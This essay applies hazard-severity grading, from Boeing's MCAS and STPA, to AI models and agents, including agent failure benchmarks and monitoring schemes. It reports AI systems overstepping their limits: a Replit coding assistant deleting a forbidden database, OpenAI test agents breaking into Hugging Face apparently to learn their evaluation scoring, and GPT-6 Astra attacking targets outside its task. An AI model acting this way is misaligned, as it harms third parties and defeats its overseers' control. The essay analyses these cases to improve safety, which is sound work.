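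The most important change was to require that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. When the FAA and Boeing reviewed the system under this rule, they found that an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers would also have needed a quick response. Boeing added a monitor that detects the faulty commands and shuts them off.

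MCAS can fall back to doing nothing because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A false activation was far more dangerous than a missed one, and Boeing could have designed for that difference from the start if it had classified the severity of a false activation correctly.

### Starting from losses

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in the *STPA Handbook*, leaves less room for such a mistake because it doesn't lower a hazard's importance on the grounds that someone will probably react in time. Analysts follow four steps:

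1. They list the losses that nobody will accept, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a dive from which the crew cannot recover.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. People count as controllers.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for situations that would produce each unsafe command, such as a false reading or a confusing display.

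Analysts assign no failure probabilities at any step. Applied to MCAS, the third step might produce the following table.

| How the command is unsafe | MCAS moves the nose down | Pilots switch off the stabiliser motor |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The aircraft approaches a stall and MCAS does nothing | The crew leaves the motor on during a malfunction |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The angle is normal but the sensor reads high | The crew cuts power while the stabiliser is far out of position |
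| It comes at the wrong time | MCAS acts again five seconds after the pilots correct it | The crew waits more than 10 seconds |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The stabiliser moves further than the pilots can counter | The crew turns the motor back on before the fault has gone |

Several of these things happened. The test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in 2012. The day before the first crash, the captain of the same Lion Air aircraft switched the motor off and then on again, and the problem returned almost immediately. He then switched the motor off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. STPA requires designers to protect against a slow pilot response, whereas Boeing assumed a quick one and rated the hazard accordingly. But such a table is easy to fill in after the crashes, and nobody can say whether an STPA team would have filled it in the same way in 2012.

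Comparisons with other methods give mixed results. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson co-wrote, reports that in several comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found, along with many more problems, often in software, and cost less. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) examines two analyses of the same collision-avoidance system for cars, one using STPA and the other using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. The two methods gave similar results. The study covers only one system, but it is a useful check on claims by STPA's developers.

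Critics object that STPA doesn't tell designers what to fix first. If analysts find 500 dangerous situations and the company can afford to prevent 50, it needs some idea of which are likely. Supporters reply that ranking them by likelihood would be guesswork for complex software. That problem doesn't apply to relays and valves, so a company can use STPA to find the hazards and still use failure rates to decide how many valves to fit.

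STPA also protects only against losses that someone has listed. An aircraft's list is fairly short because the aircraft's purpose and the things it can hit are well known.

### Models without a fixed use

The worst outcome of using a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, depends on what it is used for. A model asked for a poem can at worst write a bad one, but if a hospital lets the same model edit prescriptions, a wrong dose could kill a patient. The model and its error rate may be identical in both cases, so nobody can determine its severity class by examining the model alone.

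In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose AI models have too many possible uses for their risk to be feasibly assessed. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. She proposes that developers and auditors do the same for AI by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Makers of driverless cars already do this when they limit a car to certain roads and weather.

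For an AI model, Khlaaf's description would cover the application, the people involved, where data and commands enter or leave, the groups the system could treat unfairly, and the assets it could damage. Analysts would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. Khlaaf also warns against assuming that a model is safe because it does what its developers intended, since a system can cause harm while meeting its specification. MCAS caused harm this way when it followed its programmed rules on a false reading.

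Her framework builds on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, which sorts hazards into four severity categories. Because software failure rates are hard to determine, the standard grades software by severity and by how much control the software has, from full autonomy to no effect on safety. This suits AI models well because a designer can know the degree of control in advance.

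The approach works best when a company deploys a model for one purpose, such as answering patients' questions about appointments. It is harder to apply when a developer sells access to millions of customers and cannot foresee what they will connect to the model. The developer can test for dangerous abilities, but only the customer knows whether the model will edit poems or prescriptions. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate likelihood. One example in her paper puts biased output between one case in ten and one in 1,000, a range wide enough to change most decisions.

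### Measuring the severity of agents' failures

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by searching the web, running programs or changing records. Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds, a measure that counts a badly sorted list and a deleted database as equal failures.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and graded their failures. One of their two benchmarks simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Another language model read the records and looked for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount, failing to verify a customer's identity or making an unauthorised change. It rated each violation low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A task with several violations received the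 weight of the worst one. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare. But the researchers used only 26 customer-service tasks and ran each one five times. They left out the other tasks because earlier work had found errors in many of them. Even if all 130 runs were independent, a model that committed no severe violations in them could still have a true rate of about 2%.

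The weights are also very close together. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of tasks. If the low-severity violation is a refund $5 too small and the high-severity one exposes every customer's passport number, the second agent is much worse. Rabanser and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster, and they suggest treating any decline in it as a hard limit. But their safety score still averages mild and severe violations together.

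*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Hanson et al., 2026) adapts the categories of MIL-STD-882E so that each level leads to a response. The aim was to decide which failures a person should examine. Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI.

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated work and escalate at once |
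| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Little effect | Automatic handling |

The team tested the scheme on an early-stage AI system for auditing accounts. They created 120 sets of financial documents and planted one error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date, in each of 100 of them. Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 findings. The scheme sent 243 of them to a person and left the other 10,210 to automatic tracking, which cut the number of findings people had to review by a factor of 43.

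That reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The auditing system also failed to detect any of the planted errors. One of its faults was that it read every document as an invoice. The monitors detected this fault on every run, but the scheme rated those findings L3, "degraded but usable". A system that misses 100 errors out of 100 seems to fit the team's own definition of L2 much better.

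The cause was similar to Boeing's mistake. Boston and colleagues had given each monitor a suggested severity before the test, and the scheme routed findings by that severity alone. They intend to include probability and exposure later, which would help but wouldn't correct a severity set too low. The experiment also used no data from working businesses. Its best finding is that basic faults can hide the errors a monitor is supposed to catch, so developers should look for such faults early.

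### Grading by action

Designers can grade an agent's actions before it takes them, even if they don't know what task a user will set. Reading a file, changing it and deleting it beyond recovery differ greatly in how easily the owner can repair a mistake.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the owner undo it? | Fallback when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Private data reach the wrong person | Not once they have left the system | Continue without the file or ask for access |
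| Change a file | Wrong data spread to other work | Yes, if an earlier version exists and someone notices | Keep a copy and propose the change |
| Delete a file beyond recovery | The data are lost | No | Leave the file alone and ask a person |

The expected-cost threshold from earlier gives a rough idea of when the agent should ask. Suppose a question costs $1 of somebody's time. If restoring a changed file costs $20, the agent should ask once the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. If a mistake could destroy a database worth $200,000, the agent should ask once the chance exceeds one in 200,000, so in practice it should always ask. If a backup lets the company restore the database for $2,000, the threshold rises to one in 2,000. A backup therefore makes the agent safer and lets it ask less often, without any change to the model.

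Like the plant's pump, these protections must be outside the program's control. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a customer's working database even though its instructions forbade this. The assistant could not have deleted the database if its account had lacked permission to do so.

Designers can't judge severity from the type of action alone. Changing one number in a file that sets a reactor's pressure limit could be far worse than deleting 1,000 holiday photographs. Actions that look harmless can also cause damage in combination. Reading a password does no damage until the agent uses it somewhere else. Designers therefore have to grade the action together with the data it affects and everything else the agent can reach.

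### An evaluation that harmed a real company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People would normally expect a wrong score to be the worst outcome of an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

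The evaluation was as harmless as a game of Go when judged by its purpose, but that judgement was correct only while the agents stayed inside the test. Aviation's rule on single faults would have put the evaluation in a more severe class, because if the barrier around a group of skilled hacking agents fails, other people's computers are exposed, whatever the agents' task is.

Anthropic also misjudged this. Later that month, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In all these cases the harm came before or outside normal deployment, so a severity assessment made just before release would have been too late.

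### Developers' severity thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that link a model's most dangerous abilities to restrictions on its use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and the Critical level if it could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model it also requires them during development, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place.

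The severity class can change quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a release as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. Seven months later it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to its full cyber abilities.

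OpenAI has also withheld a model for a different reason. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. The Critical level describes how much harm a model could do, while whether it stays in scope affects how likely it is to do harm without being asked. Developers need to test both, because a capable model that stays within its limits may be safer than a weaker one that does not.

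Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version relies on plans for future safeguards and on risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it also dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company did pause some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and stopped external cyber evaluations.

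The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor takes the lead. That may be true, but the change means the response no longer depends only on severity. Two models with the same dangerous abilities could receive different treatment because of what another company is doing, whereas a safety inspector would not let a plant exceed its pressure limit just because a rival plant did.

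### Who assigns the class

Developers mostly decide for themselves which threshold a model has reached. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, since a model can help experts without enabling new weapons. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, and a higher classification would have cost the company money.

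Boeing was in a similar position. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it later let the company approve the remaining safety analyses that covered MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a 2013 record in which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, on the day Boeing approved a more powerful version of MCAS, an employee asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about that version.

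Developers can answer that they know their systems best and that outside review is slow. The FAA's review of the MAX changes supports the second point, since it took more than 40 staff, 60,000 hours and 22 months. AI companies release new models every few months, and no regulator could give each one that much attention. A regulator could still concentrate on the highest severity classes, as the FAA did when it kept every decision about the new MCAS for itself.

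Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) study safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that most safety cases for advanced AI come too late. The developer finishes the model, fails to find a serious problem and concludes that it can release the model. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout design, not because test flights don't end in crashes. They want developers to identify hazards before training and change the training if necessary, for instance to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

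The Hugging Face attack strengthens their case, because the agents did harm while OpenAI was still testing them. But an early assessment can go out of date. Boeing began assessing MCAS years before the first flight, and its assumptions became wrong when the system grew more powerful. Developers of AI models face this problem more often, because they may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. They need to repeat the assessment whenever the model's abilities, tools or access change, not only before release.

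Outside checks are becoming more common. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

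Evaluators will need the companies' own test results as well as access to the finished models. The FAA's pilots flew the more powerful MCAS during certification and did not discover how dangerous it was. The clearest warning, a record of a test pilot taking more than 10 seconds to respond, stayed in Boeing's files until after the crashes.
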